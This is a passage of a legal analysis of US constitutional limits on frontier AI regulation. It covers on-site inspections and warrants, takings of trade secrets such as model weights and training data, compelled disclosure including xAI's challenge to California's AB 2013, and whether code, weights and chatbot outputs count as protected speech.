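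The sponsors have time to address this, since Representative Don Beyer said in November that they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). They could make evaluators' access a condition of a licence to train or release the largest models. They could also provide for administrative warrants that last 90 days, list the models and systems evaluators may examine, and need a judge's approval to renew. For ten developers, that would mean 40 warrants a year, which is not much work for the courts. However, no court appears to have approved a warrant for an evaluator to stay indefinitely, and a judge might be less willing to approve 90 days of continuous presence than a visit of a day or two.

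### When a right of entry is a taking

Even a search that satisfies the Fourth Amendment might require the government to pay compensation. California used to let union organisers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this was a taking because the state had appropriated the growers' right to keep people off their land. The growers didn't have to show that they had lost money, and the access was a taking even though the organisers came only on some days.

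The rule gave union organisers access for at most 360 hours a year. A government evaluator who worked eight hours a day for 250 days would spend 2,000 hours on a developer's premises. Using a private verification organisation instead of government staff wouldn't solve the problem, since the union organisers were private too.

But Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Court that the government can require access in return for a permit, licence or registration, and that it should have little difficulty showing that reasonable health and safety inspections meet the *Dolan* conditions. His examples included inspections of pesticides, drugs and nuclear materials. He also excluded from the ruling isolated trespasses and entries that the common law has always allowed, such as a reasonable search or an entry to avert a disaster. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that the ruling still left many ordinary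 inspection laws in doubt.

A licensing statute with defined safety tests would probably fall within the allowance in *Cedar Point*. Resident evaluators without a licensing scheme are more open to challenge, as are officials who use their access for purposes other than safety, such as learning how a developer's chips compare with a rival's. If a developer won, the government would most likely owe compensation comparable to the rent on an office, unless the evaluators had also taken secrets. It is unclear whether *Cedar Point* applies to evaluators who log in over a network without entering the property.

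### Foreign inspectors in American chemical plants

The United States has already made a much more intrusive inspection scheme comply with the Fourth Amendment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague check private plants that make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Routine inspections cover plants that a country has declared. A challenge inspection can cover any site, declared or not, where another country alleges a violation. A treaty can't override the Constitution, so the inspectors needed a lawful way to enter American plants.

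The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, proposed that officials first ask for consent, which they expected to get in most cases because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If a declared plant refused, they would seek an administrative warrant. An undeclared site might require a criminal warrant, with probable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. The department admitted that there would sometimes be too little evidence for a criminal warrant, so the inspection could not go ahead. The United States would still be complying with the treaty, because it lets a country take its constitutional obligations on searches and property into account when granting access for a challenge inspection.

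The Senate tightened the warrant requirements when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. The last of its 28 conditions required the government to obtain a warrant for any inspection without consent. A challenge inspection required a criminal warrant, even at a declared plant, and a routine inspection required an administrative warrant. Congress included this condition in the 1998 implementing act.

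Under the act, as published in GovInfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, officials must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, officials can ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue the warrant if the government's sworn statement covers a fixed list of points, including the purpose of the inspection, the areas and documents involved, and the earliest start and latest finish. The statement must also show that the inspectors chose the plant by the treaty's procedures. For plants that handle the least restricted of the listed chemicals, software must choose at random, taking account of geography and what the inspectors already know about each site.

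The act also limits how often inspectors can visit. For most kinds of plant, the government has to show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. The national total of inspections at lower-risk plants can't exceed 20 a year. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is unlawful, but owners are free to withhold consent, so this ban presumably applies only once a judge has issued a warrant.

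Other provisions protect secrets. Inspectors can't examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the treaty requires it. The owner decides who takes any chemical sample, and no sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States. The President can refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The President can also object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection (OpenJurist's *Title 22*).

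If secrets leak anyway, the company can sue the United States, which has waived its immunity from such claims. The company must produce initial evidence that an inspector took or disclosed its confidential information without authorisation, and the government must then disprove it. The court considers, among other things, how valuable the information was and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. According to FAS's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation*, the company must give a year's notice before it sues for a taking, and the government must use that year to seek redress through diplomacy. Inspectors whose acts made the United States liable face at least ten years of sanctions, as do foreign companies that knowingly helped them leak the information.

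The act also bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the act or the treaty, as a condition of receiving a federal contract or a benefit such as a licence.

### What an AI treaty could copy

A treaty on frontier AI could use the same sequence of consent, administrative warrant and criminal warrant. Countries would declare their largest data centres and training runs, and inspectors would choose among them by a published formula. This would give an American judge the neutral plan that *Barlow's* requires. The treaty should also contain the clause on constitutional obligations, so that the United States wouldn't be in breach if a judge refused a warrant.

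The rule on samples is perhaps the most useful part for AI, because a copy of a model's weights is the entire product, whereas a chemical sample reveals only what is in one tank. An AI treaty could require inspectors to run their tests on the developer's own machines or in a secure American laboratory and take away only the results. The shifting burden of proof would also suit AI. If a foreign rival released a suspiciously similar model six months after an inspection, that would be good initial evidence for the developer's claim, and the government would have to show that the inspectors were not responsible. Knowing this, developers would have less reason to refuse consent.

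Other parts would need changing. The exclusion of research data would cover much of what AI inspectors want, including training records and internal test results, unless the treaty expressly required access to them. The ban on waivers would conflict with any licence that made inspection a condition. If the President could refuse inspections on national security grounds, China would surely want the same power, and both countries would be tempted to use it to shield the models that worried the other.

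The hardest case is a secret training run at an undeclared site. Officials would need probable cause of a crime, so Congress would first have to make undeclared training a crime. Satellite pictures and electricity bills might show that a building was full of chips, but not whether the chips were training a forbidden model or serving an ordinary one. The foreign government making the accusation might have better evidence from a spy but refuse to give it to an American judge. The Chemical Weapons Convention is little help as a precedent, because no country requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

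### Copying the hypothetical developer's weights

A regulator would find it harder to get a copy of the weights than to visit the company or test its system, whether it relied on a warrant, a subpoena or consent.

Under an administrative warrant, a regulator could copy a model's weights before the developer's lawyers reached a judge. Two terabytes of weights, for example, would take about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second. A careful judge would ask in advance whether the statute clearly allows copying and why testing on the developer's machines isn't enough. Given what Casper and colleagues found about de facto white-box access, the regulator may have no good answer to the second question unless it distrusts the machines or fears that someone will destroy the evidence. The judge would most likely authorise testing on site and postpone any copying until the developer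 has had a hearing.

A criminal warrant would avoid some of these questions, because federal rules expressly allow officers to copy electronic files and examine them later. But the regulator would need evidence of a crime and a reason to think the weights would help prove it.

A subpoena gives the developer time but little else. A demand for one file is definite, and the file is obviously relevant to how the model behaves, so the demand would easily pass the *Morton Salt* test. The developer would have to argue that handing over a file that cost $1 billion to create is an unreasonable burden, and offer on-site testing instead. The regulator couldn't avoid this argument by sending someone to copy the file on the spot. Higginson cites a case in which a Texas official violated a doctor's rights by copying documents in his office under a subpoena he had had no chance to contest. If the dispute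 lasted as long as Spirit's, the developer would earn $9.1 billion from the model in the meantime, and a newer model would probably have replaced it. A court could at least order the developer to preserve the weights until it decided, which would cost little more than storage.

Under a licensing requirement, delay hurts the developer instead of the regulator. If the developer can't release its next model until it hands over the weights, and that model would earn $20 million a day, a 20-day argument costs it $400 million. The developer would be under great pressure to give in, and would compare its position to that of the Texas companies that had to risk their existence to get a hearing. The regulator could answer that the developer is waiting for permission, not being punished for refusing. A court might accept that answer if the licence condition lets evaluators run their tests, but is much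 less likely to accept it if the condition lets the government keep the weights, because a permanent copy adds little to the testing and is hard to describe as an inspection.

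## Compelled disclosure: trade secrets and compelled speech

Information that a developer gives a regulator in confidence remains secret, but the secrecy is lost if the regulator publishes it or orders the developer to publish it. Lawyers call both confidential submission and publication "disclosure", but the two raise different constitutional problems. When the regulator keeps the information to itself, the developer's main objection is under the Fourth Amendment, and that objection will usually fail if the demand is relevant and the developer had a chance to contest it. Publication gives the developer two stronger claims: that the government has taken its trade secret without paying, and that it is forcing the developer to speak.

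### Why AI developers rely on secrecy

Trade secret law is often the only intellectual property law that protects an AI developer's work, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights. Patents cover only inventions that an applicant can define precisely, and they exclude abstract ideas, which rules out many new algorithms and model architectures. Much AI progress also comes from better data selection, more computing power and know-how, which are hard to describe in a patent application.

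Unlike a patented invention, a secret training method loses its legal protection once it becomes public. Even partial information can be used against a developer. Rivals can train a cheaper model to imitate its model's answers, and someone who knows where it collects its data can plant corrupted examples there.

Trade secrets can cover more than weights and algorithms. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, includes among them failed approaches and even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability. The weights of a hosted model easily qualify. A statement that a company trained its model on public websites probably doesn't, because rivals learn very little from it.

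### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Before Monsanto could sell its pesticides, it had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which required submitting research on their effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on this research. The EPA wanted to use it to consider rivals' applications and to disclose some of it to the public.

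Congress had changed the rules twice, so the Court divided Monsanto's data into three periods.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide statute said | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the EPA could disclose the data or use it for rivals | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data that qualified as a trade secret, or use it for a rival without the owner's consent | Yes, if it destroyed the data's value |
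| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could use the data for rivals, subject to time limits and payments, and could disclose most health and safety data | No |

The Court applied the Penn Central test and found one factor, the company's reasonable expectations, strong enough to decide the case. Between 1972 and 1978, the government had explicitly promised secrecy. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to register its pesticides anyway. Before 1972, it had no promise to rely on and worked in a long-regulated industry. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the pre-1972 data, because a general federal statute already made it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority.

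Even for the data from the middle period, Monsanto couldn't stop the EPA. It had to seek payment, first through arbitration where the statute provided it and then by suing the United States. The Court set aside an injunction against the law and left the EPA free to proceed, so Hattingh is wrong to write that it struck down part of the law. A *Monsanto* victory would be little help to a developer that wants to keep its training methods out of a federal report, since the methods would become public and the developer would be paid later.

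The case also shows that the government can take a trade secret without publishing it. If an AI regulator tested the hypothetical developer's model in confidence and then used the model's weights to help a rival build a competing product, the developer would have a claim much like Monsanto's.

### Tobacco recipes and drug prices

A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck the law down. Musser says this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

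The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One applied the rule for regulations that destroy all of a property's value, since a published recipe is no longer a trade secret. The other thought this rule covered only land, but found a taking under the Penn Central test. Massachusetts had never promised the companies secrecy, but as Hattingh reads the decision, it was enough that American law had traditionally let them keep their recipes secret. That makes the decision much more useful to AI developers than *Monsanto*, although it binds only courts in the First Circuit.

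A court struck down the whole Massachusetts statute largely because it gave companies no way to claim compensation. But in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts should not block a taking as long as the owner can sue for compensation. A judge today might therefore leave a similar law in force if the state's own courts could order the state to pay.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, was much less protective of trade secrets in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain certain price increases, including the "financial and nonfinancial factors" behind them. The state publishes the reports online and can include trade secrets if it decides that the public interest requires it. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, challenged the law and lost on both its takings and speech claims.

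On takings, the court reasoned that drug companies choose to work in a highly regulated industry and so can't reasonably expect to keep this information secret. PhRMA told the Supreme Court that this was wrong, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026). The reasoning resembles the exception for closely regulated industries, but the two tests are separate, and an industry could be regulated heavily enough to meet one and not the other. An AI developer has a better argument than a drug company under either test because few rules yet apply to frontier AI, though each new AI statute will weaken that argument.

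On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, whether to hear PhRMA's appeal, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, counts about a dozen such requests a term among thousands of petitions. The request shows that the justices are interested but doesn't commit them to taking the case. Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* still listed the petition as pending in September, and the Solicitor General does not appear to have answered yet.

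### When the government can make a company speak

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when a law forces someone to say something in particular, but they apply more lenient tests to laws regulating commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a sale. Those tests come from two Supreme Court cases.

In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Court applied a form of intermediate scrutiny and struck down New York's ban on a utility's advertising that promoted electricity use. Under that test, if the speech concerns lawful activity and isn't misleading, the government needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

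*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio required such advertisements to add that the clients might still owe court costs. The Court upheld this requirement because an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding such facts. Under the *Zauderer* test, which is close to rational-basis review, the government can require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

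Companies and regulators disagree about how broadly *Zauderer* applies. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in support of PhRMA, argues that the Supreme Court has applied it only to correct misleading advertisements. The Ninth Circuit rejected this limit in 2019, in a case about radiation notices in mobile phone shops, and so have several other appeals courts. The Supreme Court suggested in 2018 that ordinary health and safety warnings remain lawful, but it did not fully explain which test they must pass.

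In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit treated the price reports Oregon requires as commercial speech because they give economic information about products on sale, even though they advertise nothing. It upheld the law under the *Central Hudson* test because the reports help buyers negotiate with better-informed sellers. xAI objects that by this reasoning a state could make Rolex explain how it picks who may buy a coveted watch. The objection is a good one, because nearly any fact about a product narrows the gap between what buyers and sellers know. A court that accepts narrowing that gap as a sufficient interest needs another way to decide when a state has asked for too much.

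*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) set one limit on compelled disclosure. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit blocked the reporting requirements at issue. It accepted that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but held that the reports went beyond commercial speech because they made companies express views on what counts as hate speech and whether to remove it. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that California had demanded more than it needed to inform consumers.

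A state takes less legal risk by asking an AI developer how many dangerous requests its model answered in a test than by asking whether the developer thinks the model's political answers are fair. Safety frameworks fall somewhere between the two. A description of a developer's tests is factual, but the developer could object that the framework also requires it to take a public position on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. States can reduce this risk by asking the developer to state its policy without making it defend that policy.

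In its newest decision on compelled reports, in November 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A trial court had earlier refused to block the two state laws that impose these requirements.

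A developer would hope for roughly this split. A company can calculate emissions fairly directly from the fuel it burns, while a report on climate-related financial risk requires predictions about the future. Computing power used in training is more like the emissions figure, and the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid is more like the financial risk. Indirect emissions are a less clear comparison. They are also facts, but other businesses produce them, so the reporting company may have to rely on estimates. A state that required an AI developer to report harms caused by its customers' products could face a similar challenge.

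### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, brought the first major test of how these rules apply to AI by challenging AB 2013, a California statute signed in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, the statute has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. It covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones.

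Developers must post a "high-level summary" that covers 12 topics. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes what they must report:

- who owns or supplied the datasets, and how they serve the system's purpose;
- what kinds of data they contain and roughly how many data points;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted, patented or trademarked material, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
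- how and why the developer cleaned or processed them;
- when it collected the data and first used it, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for trade secrets. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition statute.

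OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries. In its summary, OpenAI listed broad sources, such as public material and data from partners, and said it began collecting data around 2018. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It also posted a limited summary as a precaution, but said California might find the summary inadequate and demand more.

#### The takings claims

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It argued that rivals would immediately acquire any sources they learned they were missing.

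xAI's more ambitious theory was that publication would be a taking however small the loss. It relied on *Cedar Point*, in which the Supreme Court treated growers' loss of their right to exclude union organisers as an appropriation. A trade secret consists almost entirely of the right to exclude others, so xAI argued that a law requiring publication appropriates all of it. In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) says he knows of no company that has won with this theory, though one of the *Philip Morris* judges accepted something close to it. He adds that "appropriation" is an awkward description, because publication destroys a secret and doesn't put it in anyone else's possession.

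xAI's fallback was the Penn Central test. It had started building models in 2023, before California's legislature introduced the bill in January 2024, and it expected trade secret law to protect its work. It argued that publication would remove its competitive advantage and that competitors, not consumers, would benefit, because ordinary users can't judge a model from a list of datasets.

Hattingh answers that users may care whether a developer trained on personal information, and that researchers can use the summaries to look for biases or check whether test questions leaked into the training data. The benefit to competitors doesn't defeat the disclosure requirement either. In *Monsanto*, the Court accepted that helping rival pesticide makers could serve the public by avoiding duplicate research and bringing products to market sooner.

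xAI's best takings argument is that the law applies to older models. California can make disclosure a condition of doing business there, but a developer can't go back and decide not to release a 2023 model. Hattingh replies that companies in such a new industry should have expected regulation. That seems right about regulation in general, but it doesn't follow that xAI should have expected to have to publish facts about models it had already released.

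#### The speech and vagueness claims

xAI also argued that AB 2013 forces it to deliver a message it doesn't want to deliver, and that strict scrutiny should apply. It claimed that the law even discriminates by viewpoint, because it exempts security and aviation systems, and because a legislative analysis said the summaries would help to identify biases. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the argument about exemptions weak and notes that the statute doesn't ask developers to report on bias. A developer of defence software has no particular viewpoint that a developer of writing software lacks, so he is probably right.

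xAI's comparison with *X Corp.* is a little better. Two of the topics ask for purposes: how the datasets serve the system, and why the developer cleaned them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case, replies that there is no public controversy about why developers clean data. It compares the summaries to ingredient labels, and says that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the hearing when they were arguing about trade secrets.

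Finally, xAI called the law unconstitutionally vague. California had not defined "dataset", and the company said it couldn't tell whether a high-level summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

#### Why the judge refused an injunction

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" made it hard to rule in the company's favour (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*).

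A court can't decide whether the government has taken property until the owner says what the property is. xAI had explained at length why AI developers in general value their data, but it had not identified a specific secret and shown that a high-level summary would reveal it. If xAI had found an unusually good way to filter medical articles, for example, it could say publicly that it filters its data without describing the filter. Having a valuable method therefore isn't enough to support its claim.

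The vagueness claim made the trade-secret claim harder to prove, because if nobody can tell how much detail the law requires, it is difficult to show that it requires disclosing a secret. The general summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic also suggested that developers could comply without revealing much, though California had not said whether it considered those summaries adequate.

A company can avoid xAI's mistake without publishing its secrets. Courts often let parties file confidential evidence under seal, and xAI cited protective orders for training data in other lawsuits. Under seal, xAI could have shown the judge one specific method, the sentence the statute would make it publish, and evidence of what a rival could do with that sentence.

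Judge Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its First Amendment claim, but an injunction required a likelihood of success. He also found too little evidence to decide the vagueness claim in xAI's favour. He did not make a final ruling on whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

#### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a question *Stolfi* also left open. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The trial court has paused its proceedings, and developers still have to post their summaries.

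The level of scrutiny a court applies could matter more than who wins the case. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling requiring strict scrutiny would threaten the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis for suing. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about products.

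xAI will probably lose this appeal. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit has to follow *Stolfi*, which makes strict scrutiny hard to reach, and xAI has a thin record on trade secrets. The panel could still distinguish *Stolfi*, because Oregon's manufacturers report to an agency whereas AI developers must publish the summaries themselves. If the Supreme Court takes PhRMA's case, it could change the test for both laws.

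### Promises of secrecy and payment

Musser offers legislators four pieces of advice. They should use performance standards instead of disclosure where they can. When a company submits information to get a benefit such as a licence, legislators should avoid promising secrecy they may later want to end. They should give companies a way to claim compensation outside the courts, as the pesticide statute did with arbitration. And they should be ready to defend a law in court using the traditional allowances for emergencies and public health.

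The advice on compensation is probably the most valuable. Courts are unlikely to strike down a whole statute if it provides compensation, and arbitrators can value a secret without exposing it in a public trial. The drawback is cost, since a state that had to pay for the data methods behind a $1 billion model might decide not to publish them.

Legislators will find it harder to decide how much secrecy to promise developers. California's SB 53 lets frontier developers redact trade secrets from their published safety documents and keeps them out of the state's public reports. Sokhansanj calls such clauses a safety valve that reduces the risk of takings claims. Hattingh warns that they may lead developers to expect permanent secrecy, which would strengthen their claims if a later legislature sought more disclosure. He would allow publication where the public needs the information to understand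 a catastrophic risk, and would let the state contest a redaction after hearing from the developer.

Both are right, but about different periods. Suppose California amended SB 53 in 2028 to let the state publish everything it received. The hypothetical developer's reports from 2026 and 2027 would be like the data Monsanto submitted under a promise of secrecy, and publishing trade secrets from them might well be a taking. Reports submitted after the amendment would be like the data Monsanto submitted after 1978. California could avoid most of the takings claims by applying the amendment only to new reports.

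Some scholars object that the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine bars the government from using a licence to make a company give up its property in a trade secret. *Monsanto* is the best answer to this objection, because the Court accepted such a bargain for pesticides. But *Horne* later limited that reasoning by distinguishing dangerous pesticides from raisins. Musser's advice should therefore work well for a real licence to release frontier models, backed by evidence that they are dangerous. It is less useful for a law like AB 2013, which applies to nearly all generative AI and gives developers only permission to keep offering an ordinary product in California.

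### Weights shown to a regulator

A developer has a weak takings claim if a regulator examines the model's weights on the developer's own machines and tells nobody what they contain. The weights remain secret, and the developer still controls them and can earn $20 million a day from the model. Its compelled speech claim is also weak, because it isn't making a statement to the public.

The takings claim becomes stronger if the government keeps a copy. The developer could compare the copy to the raisins the government took for itself in *Horne*, but the developer would still have the original, whereas the growers lost their raisins. A court might find no taking unless the government used the copy for something other than testing, such as training its own model.

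Theft is a bigger danger to the developer, and the Constitution may not protect against it. If hackers stole the regulator's copy, a court could well hold that the government's carelessness was not a taking of property. Developers therefore have reason to want a clause like the one in the chemical weapons legislation, which lets a company sue the United States if an inspector reveals its secrets. Such a clause would also give the regulator a good reason to leave the weights with the developer.

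### Audit reports held in confidence

Constitutional objections are unlikely to stop a government from requiring an audit report if it keeps the report confidential. *Morton Salt* allows agencies to demand new reports about whether a company is obeying the law. A confidential report also avoids most of the arguments in *xAI v. Bonta*. On appeal, xAI itself tried to distinguish *Stolfi* by contrasting reports to the government with disclosures to the public.

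The statute still needs to keep trade secrets in the report confidential by exempting them from public-records requests, limiting which officials can read them, and barring the auditor from using them in work for a rival. Federal officials already risk prosecution under a federal criminal law if they reveal trade secrets without legal authority, but that law may not cover state employees and private auditors. A developer that showed a serious gap in these protections might persuade a court to delay the report until the state fixed the gap.

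### Published audit findings

Requirements to publish audit findings are the most open to challenge, and the outcome depends heavily on what the findings contain. Suppose an auditor reports that the hypothetical developer's model gave usable instructions for a cyberattack in three of 200 attempts. That is a fact about a product on sale, and it would give rivals almost no help in building a better one. A law requiring the developer to publish it should survive under *Zauderer*, and probably under *Central Hudson* too.

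The developer would have a better case against publishing how the auditor got the result, if this revealed the model's architecture or an original testing method. It could also object to a required statement such as "this model is unsafe". In 2023, the Ninth Circuit blocked a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, ruling that it wasn't purely factual and uncontroversial because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about some of the dangers of AI.

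A government can avoid the compelled-speech claim by publishing the findings itself, since the developer then says nothing. The takings claim remains if the findings contain trade secrets. If the agency gave the developer ten days to propose redactions, it would learn which passages were in dispute before publishing them, and a judge could then block those passages without suppressing the test results.

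## Whether stopping a model restrains speech

Unlike a disclosure rule, which makes a developer speak, a shutdown order stops the developer's model from answering anyone. Developers are likely to call such an order a prior restraint, because a court that agreed could block it with an injunction and let the model go back online.

The argument that stopping a model unconstitutionally restrains speech has four steps: the model's weights or outputs are speech; an order to halt the model, or a rule that it needs a licence, targets that speech; the order or rule is therefore a prior restraint; and it fails the scrutiny that prior restraints receive. Even the first step is open. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's answers are speech.

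### Source code

The slogan "code is speech" comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department refused him an export licence. In 1999, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. It held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licensing rules an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and too much time to decide. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended before it ruled again, so *Bernstein* binds no court, though lawyers still cite it.

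In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas as musicians use a score. But it said courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it, and it chose intermediate scrutiny.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit said that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech, communication with a program's user sometimes is, and code that one programmer sends another to read presumably is. The court still upheld the ban on posting the program, because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock discs.

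A more recent appeals decision narrows the slogan considerably. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who aren't registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held for the Third Circuit that purely functional code gets no First Amendment protection, and that anyone who claims protection must show that the particular use of code burdened by the law expresses ideas. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score can't carry out a task. She also borrowed Kerr's observation that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to do it. The company lost because it hadn't explained what its files expressed, although the trial court had given it a chance to do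 so.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all "communicative computer code" or only code with further signs of expressiveness. The Court told New Jersey in September to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026). A win for the company would help AI developers protect their source code. It would help less with weights, because a developer would still have to show that a file of numbers is communicative.

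### Weights

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms that engineers use to train and run a model, but not its weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with each other, but nobody discusses a model's weights number by number. The weights' function is to control how a machine responds to an input. Rozenshtein (2024) makes the same point in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* by printing a toy model's source code next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software.

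Both works compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer executes. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, because it had no evidence about how people use it to express ideas. Mark and Scher go too far when they write that the court denied it protection. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that object code is protected when programmers use it to communicate with each other. The comparison makes the government's argument plausible but doesn't settle it. The Third Circuit's test helps the government more, because the developer has to prove an expressive use.

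Some developers could prove that they release a model's weights to communicate something. A researcher might release a small model with a deliberate flaw so that colleagues can practise finding it, and the weights would be part of what she is telling them. Rozenshtein accepts that a person might also publish weights to protest against regulation. Even then, he says, the government would win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary. A company that releases weights so that customers can run its product would have a much weaker claim.

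EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did, because people need these tools to express themselves. This argument is stronger for a model's outputs than for its weights, because customers of a hosted model never receive the weights but lose access to its answers when the model is stopped.

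### Outputs

A federal court in Florida considered whether chatbot output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The broadcaster WUFT (2025) reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. *The Listener's First Amendment* stresses that she declined to decide the question at an early stage, after the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

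Scholars and advocates disagree about whether AI outputs are protected speech. Salib (2024) argues that they are not and that protecting them would threaten safety laws. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues the opposite, that outputs are information the public has a constitutional right to receive. Mark and Scher take a middle position, protecting the output as the user's own speech even if the model distorts what the user meant. They are wary of relying on the audience alone, because having a listener doesn't make something a speaker.

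The tree is a poor comparison for a chatbot's answer, because the answer consists of sentences that somebody asked for. A court could follow *Lamont*, the case about political mail from abroad, and protect a user who asks a model to explain a tax bill, without deciding whether the model or its developer is speaking. This is probably the developer's safest argument at the first step, and *Garcia* suggests that the developer can raise the users' rights itself.

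That route doesn't cover commands that a model working as an agent sends directly to other software, with no person reading them. Under *Corley*, instructions to a computer are not protected speech. The Second Circuit had already denied protection to a currency-trading program whose sellers told customers to follow its signals without using their own judgement. An agent that breaks into a company's network by generating text is not speaking to anyone.

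### What the order targets

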